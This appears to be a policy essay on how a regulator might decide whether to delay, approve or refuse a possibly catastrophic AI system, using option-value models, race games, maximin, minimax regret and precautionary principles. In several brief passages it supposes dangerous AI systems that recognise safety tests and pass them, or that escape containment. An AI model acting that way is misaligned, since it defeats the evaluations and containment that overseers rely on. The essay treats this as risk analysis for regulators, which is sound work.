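The dam is an all-or-nothing choice, but many decisions are about how much to do. In these, the prospect of learning can be a reason to do either more or less today. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a general condition for telling which, and Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) restate it in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. Suppose people do an amount *x* today, then learn something, and then choose as well as they can. Let *J*(*x*, *π*) be the value of that future if their beliefs after learning are *π*. The slope of *J* in *x* is how much a little more activity today would help or hurt them later.

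Better information makes people's eventual beliefs vary more, without changing the average belief. If the slope is a concave function of beliefs (one that curves downward), this extra variation lowers its average, so people should do less today. If it is convex, they should do more. In one of Epstein's examples, a firm must buy machines before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. The prospect of learning the price is a reason to buy fewer machines if workers can easily replace them, and more if they can't.

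Gollier and colleagues apply the condition to a substance that people like to use but that may be toxic. Any damage depends on how much they use in total. Scientists will report on the toxicity before the second period. Should people use less in the first period because they expect the report?

The report will let people use the substance more sensibly later. That makes them better off on average and so less worried about the future, which favours using more now. But their later use will also depend on what the scientists find, which makes the future less certain, and people who dislike that uncertainty will cut back now to protect themselves. This second effect is larger only if people's prudence (how strongly they save when their future becomes less certain) is more than twice their aversion to risk. With the kind of utility function that Jones uses, this requires a γ below 1, whereas economists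 mostly use values above 1.

In a simulation with γ at 0.5, expecting good information later cuts first-period use from 10 to 4, or to less than 2 if people can't remove the substance once it has built up. With γ at 2, expecting information raises first-period use when people can remove the substance, and has no consistent effect when they can't. So "be careful now, because science will soon tell us more" is a weaker argument than it sounds. But the results only compare people who expect information with people who face the same risk and expect none, so they don't show that caution is a mistake.

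Narain and colleagues think the exceptions matter less than this suggests. They argue that the condition on prudence is sufficient but not necessary for the prospect of learning to favour flexibility, and that the two genuine exceptions they examine are rather special and probably unimportant in practice. Fisher, one of the colleagues, helped make the original 1974 argument, so he is defending his own earlier work.

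The regulator can mostly ignore this dispute, because it has to say yes or no to a single system. In the running example, a better chance of exposing the danger always makes delay more attractive. The dispute matters more to a government deciding how fast a whole industry may scale up.

### Learning by waiting

How much can be learned from a delay depends on where the information comes from. In learning by waiting, it comes from time and research while the technology's scale stays fixed, whereas in learning by doing, it comes from scaling the technology up or using it. Two economic models of AI adoption give nearly opposite results because one allows only learning by waiting and the other only learning by doing.

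Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, allow only learning by waiting. They imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. With probability *μ*, a disaster is coming in which the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses. If it is coming, it arrives at a rate of *λ* per year, and some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. As long as nothing happens, people become more confident:

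d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*).

In their numerical example, the probability that a disaster is coming, *μ*, starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. When it does, half of the sectors that have switched are stuck with the new technology, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. The sectors with the least to lose should switch first. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology's growth rate is 0.6 percentage points higher than the old one's, and almost 60 years if it is 1.8 points higher.

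In this model, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so people stuck with it suffer more. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit far in the future, so a few years' delay matters less. The result holds only when the damage is large, and only after an initial period. By the model's formula, the faster-growing technology should start to spread after about 9 years and the slower one after about 18, although the faster one finishes spreading later.

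These long delays depend on the assumption that disaster arrives at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this for simplicity, but add that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is reasonable for disinformation or cyberattacks, since a few criminals can show what is possible, but it doesn't fit a system that nobody has built. The regulator would learn very little about the developer's system from forty uneventful years without it, unless researchers used the time well.

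### Learning by doing

Some information can be gained only by going ahead with development. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the coast of California, where people have to drill to find out whether a field is worth developing. They thought such cases unusual in environmental policy, because biologists can study the medicinal properties of plants without clearing the land. When information comes only from development, the case for some development is stronger. How much is needed depends on how quickly it yields information, and a few exploratory wells may be enough.

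In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) treats AI like the oil field. The model has two periods. Adopting AI fully brings a benefit *b* in each period and, with probability *μ*, a larger damage *d*. People discover the harm only by adopting AI. If AI is harmful and they adopt it at a rate *x* between 0 and 1, they find out with probability *x*. They discount the second period by a factor *δ*.

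Take a benefit of 1, a damage of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9. If nobody ever learned anything, adoption would be worthwhile when 1 − 10*μ* is positive, so up to a probability of 10%. Now suppose that people can learn by adopting, and can undo the adoption. At a probability of 15%, they expect to lose 0.5 in the first period. But there is an 85% chance that AI proves harmless and earns 1 in the second, which is worth 0.77 today, and if it proves harmful they drop it. It is worth taking the first loss to find out. In general, adoption pays when

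*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* > 0, so *μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*) = 1.9/10.9, or about 17%.

The 2024 draft has *d* − *δb* in the denominator, which would give 21%, but the algebra in its proof leads to *d* + *δb*.

If people can't undo the adoption, they still learn everything from adopting fully, but too late to help. Full adoption is then best only if the probability of harm is at most 1/(1.9 × 10 − 0.9), or about 5.5%. Above that, partial adoption is better because it gives them some chance of finding the harm before they commit to more. With these numbers, it remains worthwhile up to a probability of about 12%. At 11%, for instance, people should adopt at a rate of 44% if they can learn by doing, but not at all if they expect to learn nothing.

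Gans also considers "lab learning", in which researchers can find the harm without anyone adopting AI. The table gives the highest probability of harm at which full adoption in the first period is best. The last row is for the case where researchers find half of all harms in the laboratory.

| How people find out about the harm | Adoption can be undone | Adoption can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| They don't | 10% | 10% |
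| Only by adopting | 17% | 5.5% |
| Only in the laboratory | 10% | 7.1% |

If the damage is 100 instead of 10, every figure in the table falls to roughly a tenth of its value. Learning still favours faster adoption only in the reversible column, and only if the learning comes from adoption itself.

Gans considers harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and disruption to schools. Researchers can measure in a laboratory how a new social media algorithm affects a volunteer, but not how millions of people will change their behaviour once they all use it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the study for general readers, concludes that "the case for a pause is a case for learning about those harms" while the pause lasts. Someone who expects to learn nothing should not pause unless they are very worried.

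A limited trial is a middle option between keeping a system in the laboratory and releasing it fully. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that the regulator first choose between releasing an algorithm immediately and testing it in a sandbox, a restricted setting. After a trial, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to release the algorithm or withdraw it. This works for the developer's system only if the sandbox contains it.

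### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Real regulators learn in both ways at once, usually from a developer that knows more than they do. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models this situation. A technology is either good or bad for society, and its developer can scale it up but never back down. The developer learns at least as much as the regulator and is more willing than society to take risks, perhaps because it bears less of the harm or keeps more of the gain.

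An adaptive speed limit caps the technology's scale in each period. The regulator uses what it knows at the time to set the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself. The cap can rise or stay the same. The developer pays nothing while it stays below the cap and is forbidden to exceed it.

The regulator doesn't know what the developer might learn privately or how much risk it wants to take. According to the first theorem, no rule the regulator could write, including a tax on scale, guarantees a better worst-case result than the speed limit. If the developer wants to go faster than the cap, the cap stops it, and the regulator does as well as if it had been in charge. If the developer goes slower, it has learned something worrying or sees value in waiting to learn more. Because the developer is more willing to take risks than society is, anything that makes it hold back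 would have made the regulator hold back too, so its private knowledge can only help.

The second theorem is that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never later have reason to replace. Under other rules, a developer that expected the regulator to replace the rule could stop or continue just to influence the new one.

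Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) explain in *Robust Technology Regulation* why they want a hard cap when developers say they learn as they go. Each period without harm makes a developer slightly more confident that the technology is safe. This can be just enough for the developer to continue, even when a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. They call this "weak optimism" and think it arises naturally when the harm, if it comes, is sudden and extreme. A developer in this position can do more damage than one that learns nothing.

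The right level for the cap still depends on the starting probability and the losses from each error, and the theorems don't determine it. If the regulator expects no new information and no progress on safety, the best cap is the same in every period, so the speed limit becomes a fixed ceiling that the developer may reach on the first day.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also discuss the 2023 open letter in which prominent public figures called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. They say the call now seems premature, because more powerful systems haven't caused significant harm and continued scaling has taught people a great deal. They were writing in early June 2026, before the attack during UK AISI's test. Their second reason is better than their first, since a precaution can be wise even if it turns out to be a false alarm. Later models taught researchers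 things they probably couldn't have learned from GPT-4, such as how readily some models recognise a test. A six-month pause would have delayed those lessons, though perhaps only by six months.

### When the first clear signal is the catastrophe

In all these models, people who discover the harm can still respond to it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, half of the affected sectors switch back, and in Gans's irreversible case people can at least stop expanding. If the first clear signal is the catastrophe itself, learning by doing is worthless in the dangerous state, because the developer can do nothing with the knowledge that the system was dangerous. In the safe state, the developer learns that the worry was unfounded only after it has built the system.

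The running example assumes that a developer that goes ahead gets no warning in time, which may be too pessimistic. Suppose that building in small steps would give a usable warning for half of all dangerous systems, whether the developer starts now or after the year of research, and that these warnings are independent of any from the research. Going ahead would then be safer both now and after a delay, and the break-even probability for delay would rise only from 1% to 2%. At a probability of 3%, the regulator should still prefer delay unless the steps would give a warning in more than about two-thirds of dangerous cases. A developer who says "we will learn as we scale" therefore has to show that warnings would come early enough and in enough dangerous cases, and that its engineers would act on them.

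The regulator might also learn nothing from the year of research. Delay then has an expected value of 95(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, which is lower than that of going ahead for any *p* below 1. The remaining choice is between going ahead and never building, which have equal expected value when *p* is 9%.

This can favour either side. Delay used to be best between 1% and 16%, but now the regulator should approve the system between 1% and 9% and refuse it permanently between 9% and 16%. A developer who opposes a pause because nobody could learn anything from it therefore has a good argument at 3%, but a very bad one at 12%, where the same reasoning supports permanent refusal.

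The regulator can ask how much the research would have to find. The answer depends on the starting probability.

| Probability of danger | Better option if delay is unavailable | Share of dangerous systems that research must expose for delay to be best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Go ahead | Even 100% is not enough |
| 1% | Go ahead | 50% |
| 3% | Go ahead | 16% |
| 9% | Nearly equal | 5% |
| 20% | Never build | 62% |

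Waiting for research is easiest to justify when the other two options are nearly equal, because even a modest discovery can then change the decision. At 0.38%, the regulator is so confident that the system is safe that no discovery is likely enough to justify a year's delay.

At 3%, research would need to expose 16% of dangerous systems, which looks modest but isn't guaranteed. If dangerous systems recognise the tests and 90% of them pass, only running those tests would expose 10%, and the year would be wasted. Researchers would do better to use the year to find tests that the systems don't recognise.

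A delay can also be worthwhile even if it teaches nothing about whether this system is dangerous. Safety researchers might find better training methods, or engineers might build stronger containment, and either could make a dangerous system safe even if no one learned that it had been dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for this by letting a bad technology turn into a good one over time, more slowly at larger scales, and find that an adaptive speed limit is still the best rule. In the running example, suppose the year's work exposes no dangers but repairs some. At 3%, delaying is better than going ahead if it would repair more than about 15% of dangerous systems.

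Repair seems the more promising justification when a risk is unconfirmable, because it doesn't require a test that distinguishes safe systems from dangerous ones. But nobody can directly check whether the repair worked, so the regulator would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the same method removes defects that engineers have planted. How much safety such work adds per year is a further question, and the choice of measure partly depends on the answer.

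Anyone who proposes a pause should therefore say what it will teach or repair. If the aim is to learn, they could name the question, the models researchers would study, and the finding that would lead the developer to cancel. If the aim is to repair, they could name the defect and explain why a year is long enough to fix it. The signatories of the 2023 letter did part of this by proposing a repair. They asked laboratories and independent experts to spend the six-month pause developing shared safety protocols, with outside audits, though that may not have been enough time.

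### What a race does to the reward for waiting

Waiting has option value only for a developer who can keep the choice open, and a developer in a race may not be able to. Suppose two developers could each build the system in the running example, which has a 3% probability of being dangerous. Whoever builds first takes the whole benefit. If both start at the same time, each has an even chance of being first. If the system is dangerous and either developer builds it, each loses the full 1,000. If both wait, they share the research and both cancel if it reveals a danger. The table gives the expected value for one developer.

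| | The rival waits | The rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The developer waits | 31.1 | −30.0 |
| The developer goes ahead | 67.0 | 18.5 |

Going ahead is better for the developer whatever the rival does, and the same is true for the rival. So both go ahead and expect 18.5 each, although each would expect 31.1 if both waited. Neither is careless or misinformed, and each fully counts its own share of the catastrophe. Waiting produces the same knowledge as before, but a developer that waits alone loses the benefit and still bears the risk.

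Real developers have even less reason to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt a dangerous technology too fast when they bear only part of the damage, even if they aren't racing each other. With ordinary technologies, a slower firm can at least learn from the leader's mistakes. It loses that advantage if the leader's mistake causes an irreversible catastrophe that harms everyone.

A race also weakens the public case for holding back one developer, since a rival may build the dangerous system that the developer cancels. If the rival would certainly build it unless the discovery stopped them, then at 3% the delay is worthwhile only if the discovery has at least a one-in-three chance of stopping them. The kind of evidence the research produces therefore matters. The rival might well stop if its engineers could reproduce the result on their own models, but probably wouldn't because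 of a confidential report that satisfies only the developer.

If the regulator has authority over both developers, it can rule out the two outcomes in which only one goes ahead. The choice is then between 18.5 and 31.1, and both developers have reason to want the delay.

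## Choose a decision rule for disputed probabilities

A regulator with authority over both developers can end the race, but it still has to decide which probability to act on. Delay is the better choice under the AI experts' estimate of 3%, while immediate approval is better under the superforecasters' 0.38%, and the regulator may have no good basis for weighting the two. Decision theorists have proposed several rules that need less information than a weighted average.

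### Five rules and three answers

One of these rules uses the whole range of probabilities. The regulator calculates each option's expected value at the probability in the range that is worst for that option, then picks the option with the highest result. Maximin and minimax regret don't use probabilities. Under maximin, the regulator picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, it works out how far each option could fall short of the best option in each scenario, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

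| Rule | Go ahead now | Delay for a year | Never build | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at 3% | 67 | 77 | 0 | Delay |
| Expected value at 0.38% | 96 | 93 | 0 | Go ahead |
| Lowest expected value between 0.38% and 3% | 67 | 77 | 0 | Delay |
| Maximin (worst outcome) | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | Never build |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | Never build |

An option's regret is the amount by which its value falls short of the best option's value in the same circumstances. If the system is safe, the best option is to go ahead, with a value of 100. If it is dangerous, the best option is never to build it, with a value of 0.

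| Option | Regret if the system is safe | Regret if the system is dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 100 − 100 = 0 | 0 − (−1,000) = 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Delay for a year | 100 − 95 = 5 | 0 − (−500) = 500 | 500 |
| Never build | 100 − 0 = 100 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 100 |

The 500 is an average across two cases: the research finds the danger, or it doesn't. Treating them separately would raise the largest regret for delay to 1,000, and never building would still be the best option.

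Maximin and minimax regret agree here, but only minimax regret counts the benefits lost by refusing. If a safe system were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the largest regret from never building would rise to 1,000 and the regulator would delay, whereas under maximin it would refuse however large the benefit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example in which the two rules conflict. A lake is dying, and nobody knows why. A chemical might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail, and would certainly do some harm to animals that drink there. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, but maximin favours doing nothing because the worst outcome, a dead lake and sick animals, is possible only if the chemical is added. Theorists disagree about which choice is precautionary.

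Minimax regret also gives a different answer if the regulator applies it to the disputed estimates instead of the final outcomes. If 3% is right, going ahead is 10 points worse than the best option. If 0.38% is right, delay is 3 points worse than the best option, and never building is 96 points worse. Delay therefore has the smallest maximum regret. This is probably the better way to use the rule here, because the regulator has two estimates of the danger but no way to choose between them.

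Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, draws a similar distinction. Under pure uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them at all. Under bounded uncertainty, they know the probability lies within some range. Sunstein thinks pure uncertainty is rare in regulation. When uncertainty is bounded, the regulator may not need a special rule. For example, a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion is worth adopting wherever the true figure lies.

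In the running example, the range of 0.38% to 3% includes the 1% threshold for delay, so the regulator needs a rule. Going ahead and delaying both become worse as the danger becomes more probable, so the range rule amounts to using the highest probability in the range. The regulator would still delay if the upper end were 10%, but would refuse permanently if it were 20%. People who agree to use this rule can therefore continue their dispute by arguing over where the range ends, and a single alarmed expert could decide the outcome. Before it sees the forecasts, the regulator should say how it will set the ends of the range.

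A compromise rule gives some weight to each option's worst outcome and the rest to its best. Choosing that weight is much like choosing a probability. If the regulator counts a missed danger under delay as −500, as in the original table, it should delay when the weight on the worst outcome is between 1% and 16%, and refuse when it is higher. The same thresholds apply to the probability of danger, so someone who chooses a weight of 20% out of caution will make the same decision as someone who thinks the danger has a 20% probability.

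Some economists deny that probabilities are ever unknown, because people's choices reveal what they think is likely. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors also reveal probabilities when they react to a strange noise. Likewise, approving the system implies a probability below about 1% but gives the regulator no grounds for that figure.

### When refusal could also end in catastrophe

Maximin favours never building in the table only because that option's worst outcome is 0. Suppose a pandemic as bad as an escaped system, at −1,000, might strike in a few years, and a safe system would stop it. All three options could then end at −1,000, so maximin would no longer favour any of them.

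If the pandemic were slightly worse, at −1,001, maximin would require immediate approval, because never building the system would leave people exposed to the pandemic, and so would a delay that ended with the developer cancelling the system. This would be true whether the chance of a pandemic was one in a thousand or one in a billion.

Under minimax regret, the regulator's choice also changes, to delay. If the system is safe and the pandemic comes, never building is worth −1,000 and going ahead would have been worth 100, so the regret from never building is 1,100. The largest regrets from going ahead and from delay are still 1,000 and 500, so delay has the smallest. Expected value hardly changes, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of the pandemic lowers the value of never building only from 0 to −1.

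Anyone who recommends maximin therefore has to decide which disasters to include. Leaving out far-fetched ones is reasonable, but it requires at least a rough judgement of their probability. The regulator also has to judge the probability of disasters that could follow a refusal, such as a careless rival building the system first.

### The main precautionary principles

Laws and declarations usually appeal to a precautionary principle rather than to maximin or regret. Precautionary principles are a family of rules about acting against serious threats without proof. The best known are Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, and the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists wrote in 1998.

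Philosophers and lawyers have since tried to make the conditions more precise. Stephen Gardiner's version, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), draws on the conditions under which the philosopher John Rawls thought maximin reasonable. Sunstein has defended a version for catastrophic harms. Daniel Steel explains how to construct a suitable principle for each case.

| Version | Which threats count | What people may not know | What follows |
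|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible damage | Full scientific certainty may be lacking | States may not use this as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation |
| Wingspread Statement | Any harm to human health or the environment | Science may not have fully established some causes and effects | People should take precautions. Whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. The process must be open and democratic, include those affected and examine every alternative, including no action |
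| Gardiner | Outcomes that are unacceptable but realistic | Probabilities are unknown or extremely insecure | Use maximin, provided that people care little about gains above the minimum it guarantees |
| Sunstein | A worst case far worse than that of the alternative | Nobody can assign probabilities, and waiting to learn would be imprudent | Take strong protective measures, provided that this doesn't sacrifice extremely large gains |
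| Steel | Failure to meet a chosen safety target | As much as possible, as long as the principle doesn't also forbid the precaution | Take the least costly precaution that the principle consistently recommends |

Principle 15 bars one argument for inaction, but it doesn't tell the regulator what to do. That depends largely on what "cost-effective" means. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) takes it to mean that a measure's benefits exceed its costs. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) takes it to mean the least costly way of reaching a goal. On Kaivanto's reading, the regulator must still weigh costs and benefits using a disputed probability. On the other reading, it must first decide how much safety it wants.

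The Wingspread Statement doesn't mention costs, and it leaves open how much proof the developer has to provide. Kaivanto describes an even stronger version, from 2002 US Senate testimony, which would prohibit an activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Applied to an unconfirmable risk, this version would probably amount to a permanent ban, because no test short of building the system could show that it would never escape.

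Gardiner's conditions are much narrower. Sunstein repeats Gardiner's example, in which one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the probabilities, almost anyone would choose the second option, because an extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot.

The regulator could permanently refuse to allow the system or only delay it, but neither precaution clearly satisfies Gardiner's conditions. Refusal guarantees a minimum, but it may give up cures for diseases and other things that people care about a great deal. Delay gives up little, but research might miss the danger, so it guarantees no minimum. The case for refusal would be stronger if the system's only benefit were slightly better advertising.

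Critics have also questioned whether precaution has a core principle. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) replies to Gardiner that several practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than any single rule does, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong.

Sunstein supports precaution against some catastrophic risks, although he is often quoted as an opponent of it. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the maximin rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he makes exceptions. He had already applied worst-case reasoning to global warming in *Laws of Fear*. In the 2024 essay, he accepts strong measures against unknown probabilities of genuine catastrophe, including from AI, but warns that eliminating the worst case could also eliminate extraordinary gains in health and safety. His reasoning supports a year's delay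 better than a permanent refusal, because the delay gives up only 5% of the benefit.

Steel's procedure begins with a safety target. The regulator then looks for the weakest standard of evidence that doesn't lead to contradictory advice. If the regulator acted on any disaster for which someone could describe a plausible mechanism, it would have reason to reject both approval and delay, because someone could also describe how a delay might let a careless rival take the lead. To satisfy Steel's consistency requirement, the regulator would have to require stronger evidence, such as evidence from existing systems that the mechanism operates.

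Efficiency then requires choosing the least burdensome precaution that meets the target. If the probability of danger is 3%, a year's delay would leave a 1.5% chance of catastrophe, because research exposes half of the dangerous systems. The regulator should therefore delay if the target is 2%, but would have to refuse or find a better precaution if it is 1%. If the probability of danger is 0.38%, going ahead without delay would meet both targets. Steel's method prevents contradictions and needless burdens, but whether a precaution meets a target of this kind still depends on the disputed probability.

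The worst case may deserve extra weight either because people dislike not knowing the probabilities or because they dislike risking a terrible outcome even when they know them. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the second reason, aversion to risk, is the better foundation for precaution. If so, the regulator would have reason to be more cautious than expected value suggests even if the experts and superforecasters agreed on a probability.

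### Three objections to these principles

Critics often object that weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as Principle 15, are trivial. Sunstein argues that everyone already accepts that people may act without complete proof. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel replies that a weak version still rules out some ways of making decisions, including any that can't be used under uncertainty.

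The debate about AI suggests that Steel is right. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who wanted to postpone "any regulation focused on this threat" until regulators knew more. Under Principle 15, lack of certainty is not a reason for postponement. McGinnis also argued that regulation would sacrifice substantial benefits, and Principle 15 doesn't rule out that argument. So the weak principle affects the debate but can't settle it.

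The opposite objection is that strong versions forbid everything. Sunstein argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that because there are risks on all sides, a consistent attempt to avoid them would end up "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all". If approving the system might cause a catastrophe and refusing it might leave people to die in a pandemic, the regulator would have no permissible option.

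Defenders of precautionary principles call the paralysis objection a caricature, because most such principles apply only to serious threats, and the harms from acting and not acting are seldom equally bad. They are right that a principle can avoid paralysis this way, but the regulator then has to compare the threats from allowing an AI system to be built with the threats from refusing. A regulator that considers only the dangers of building, and treats refusal as safe by definition, avoids paralysis by ignoring the harm that a mistaken refusal could cause.

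The philosopher Martin Peterson raised a more formal objection in 2006, arguing that every serious version of the precautionary principle conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. Suppose, for example, that the regulator must always prefer the option less likely to end in catastrophe, but also accepts that a large enough benefit can justify a sufficiently small increase in that likelihood. The first rule would forbid some choices that the second allows, so the regulator can't follow both.

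The economist Alan Randall replies that Peterson's proof assumes too much. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proof requires a complete list of outcomes, a complete ranking of them and at least their relative likelihoods. Precautionary principles are meant for cases where some of this information is missing.

This reply is weaker for the regulator than it might be elsewhere, because the relative likelihoods of catastrophe are known even though *p* is disputed. In the running example, going ahead is twice as likely as delay to end in catastrophe, whatever the probability of danger, and never building carries no such risk. The problem Peterson describes would arise for a rule that always preferred the less likely catastrophe. But his argument doesn't rule out every useful kind of precaution, because Principle 15 has a different form and Steel's version also takes costs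 into account.

### Maximin as an argument for regulating AI

The legal scholar Matthew Tokson (2024) applies maximin to AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, written for the website Lawfare. He argues that when a majority of AI experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe, policymakers shouldn't wait for precise probabilities and should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome. He called California's bill SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, "a small step in the right direction" two weeks before the governor vetoed it.

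Maximin, which ranks options by their worst possible outcome, gives a regulator no reason to prefer this bill to doing nothing. Basic safety requirements might make extinction less likely, but developers would still build the systems, so the worst outcome would be the same with or without the bill. To improve the worst outcome, the regulator would have to stop the systems altogether.

Tokson's argument also requires the risk to be hard to quantify, but not too hard. In response to the claim that the probabilities are meaningless, he says that experts can estimate the probability of each step from past advances in AI, systems that have behaved in unintended ways, and species that humans or invasive animals have driven extinct. They can then multiply these estimates together. But the more reliable the estimates are, the less reason there is to use a rule that ignores probabilities.

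Expected value supports his conclusion better than maximin does. He says a majority of experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. That is generous, since only 38% to 51% gave such an answer in the large survey of AI researchers. But even at 10%, delay has a much higher expected value than going ahead. Unlike maximin, expected value can also justify a rule that only makes catastrophe less likely, as long as the rule's drawbacks aren't too large.

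### A low bar for taking a risk seriously

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price makes the more modest claim that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms and courts assign the burden of proof according to which error is more serious. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and courts accept that some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent.

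Price uses commercial aviation as a crude benchmark. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, so the risk is roughly one in 10 million per flight. He suggests that the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species should be no higher than this.

The regulator can accept the low bar without adopting one in 10 million as its threshold for delay. That threshold would fall from 1% to one in 10 million only if the catastrophe were 100,000 times worse than the table assumes. Some people would say extinction is that bad, but they would have to argue for it separately.

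Price's principle works better as a rule about attention. Asking engineers to look into a warning takes little effort, so even a small probability of harm can justify it. Under the principle, someone who wants the regulator to ignore the danger altogether must be confident that it is improbable enough to ignore, given what would be lost.

### Red, amber and green lights

Kaivanto starts from signal detection theory, a method for deciding how strong a signal must be before someone acts on it. A test gives each system a score, and dangerous systems tend to score higher than safe ones. The regulator intervenes if the score is above a cutoff. To minimize the expected losses from both errors, it should set the cutoff where the likelihood ratio equals

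(1 − *p*)/*p* × (loss from a false alarm)/(loss from a missed alarm).

In the running example, the losses for delay are 5 and 500. At a probability of 3%, the cutoff is about 0.32, so the regulator should delay unless the test result favours safety by more than about 3 to 1. At 0.38%, the cutoff is about 2.6, so the regulator should approve the system unless the result favours danger by at least about 2.6 to 1.

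How often the test changes the decision depends on how well it separates dangerous systems from safe ones. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and the two averages are only a fifth of a standard deviation apart. The test will then almost never change the decision. If the regulator starts from a probability of 3%, there is less than one chance in 10 million that the score will be low enough for approval. If the regulator starts from 0.38%, the chance of a score high enough for delay is about one in a million. Either regulator can therefore decide without waiting for the test, but the first will delay the system and the second will approve it.

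This gives a precise meaning to the idea that uncertainty is no excuse for postponement. If no available test is likely to change the decision, there is no point in waiting for one. Kaivanto calls intervention in such cases a red light and permission a green light. He argues that a weak precautionary principle is compatible with a weak "innovation principle", under which regulators must count the benefits they might be blocking. Both principles require the regulator to consider both errors, and the choice between intervention and permission depends on the numbers.

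In the amber range between red and green, the regulator should wait and monitor. If the averages are two standard deviations apart and the starting probability is 3%, the regulator would delay 94% of dangerous systems and 33% of safe ones, so the test result now affects the decision. Kaivanto thinks a sandbox can keep a technology in this range, because the sandbox's limits on scale and duration also limit the losses from a mistake. Meanwhile, the regulator and the developer learn more about how large those losses might be.

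However, Kaivanto doesn't think the model suits general-purpose AI systems. People could use them in so many ways that nobody can list all the possible losses. And a sandbox would limit the loss from the developer's system only if it kept the system contained.

Kaivanto also accepts that opposing groups will dispute the losses, the quality of the evidence and how much surprise a regulator should tolerate. When people stop trusting the science, even a small difference in how they weigh the two errors can put one group firmly at red and another at green. The account describes the public argument about AI well, but it doesn't give the regulator a way to resolve it.

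### Whether states already have a duty to act

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. They base this obligation on the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, together with the human right to life.

The precautionary principle began in environmental law, but treaties and courts have extended it to public health. It usually applies when there is a threat of irreversible harm, which many experts believe AI poses. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to states' duty of due diligence, which applies when there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The right to life also requires states to protect people from both private companies and the states' own officials.

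Druzin and colleagues compare the position of people threatened by AI with that of small island states in the climate negotiations of the early 1990s. Vanuatu's ambassador told the other delegates that his country couldn't wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

Their footnotes show that some of these steps are contested. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general international law. One scholar they cite thinks the principle applies only to the environment. In a 2010 dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach doesn't by itself reverse the burden of proof. That ruling counts against their suggestion that developers should have to show that their systems are safe.

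Even if the duty exists, it doesn't determine whether the regulator should delay or refuse approval. Due diligence requires a state to investigate plausible dangers and take appropriate measures, but governments can disagree about which measures are appropriate. A state that studied the experts' warning carefully and then approved the system might not breach such a duty, though one that ignored the warning might.

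It is easier to argue that the law permits precaution than that the law requires it. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeals body ruled that a government may rely in good faith on a qualified and respected minority opinion when it sets health policy. If courts treated AI the same way, a regulator that delayed a foreign developer's AI system on the advice of a minority of experts would have a reasonable defence if the developer's government challenged the delay.

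### Policies that help whichever view is right

Narayanan and Kapoor think the probabilities are too unreliable to use and would rather avoid a choice that depends on them. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people who fear superintelligence and people who regard AI as a normal technology will probably never settle their disagreement with evidence. They therefore recommend that policymakers look for robust policies, which help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

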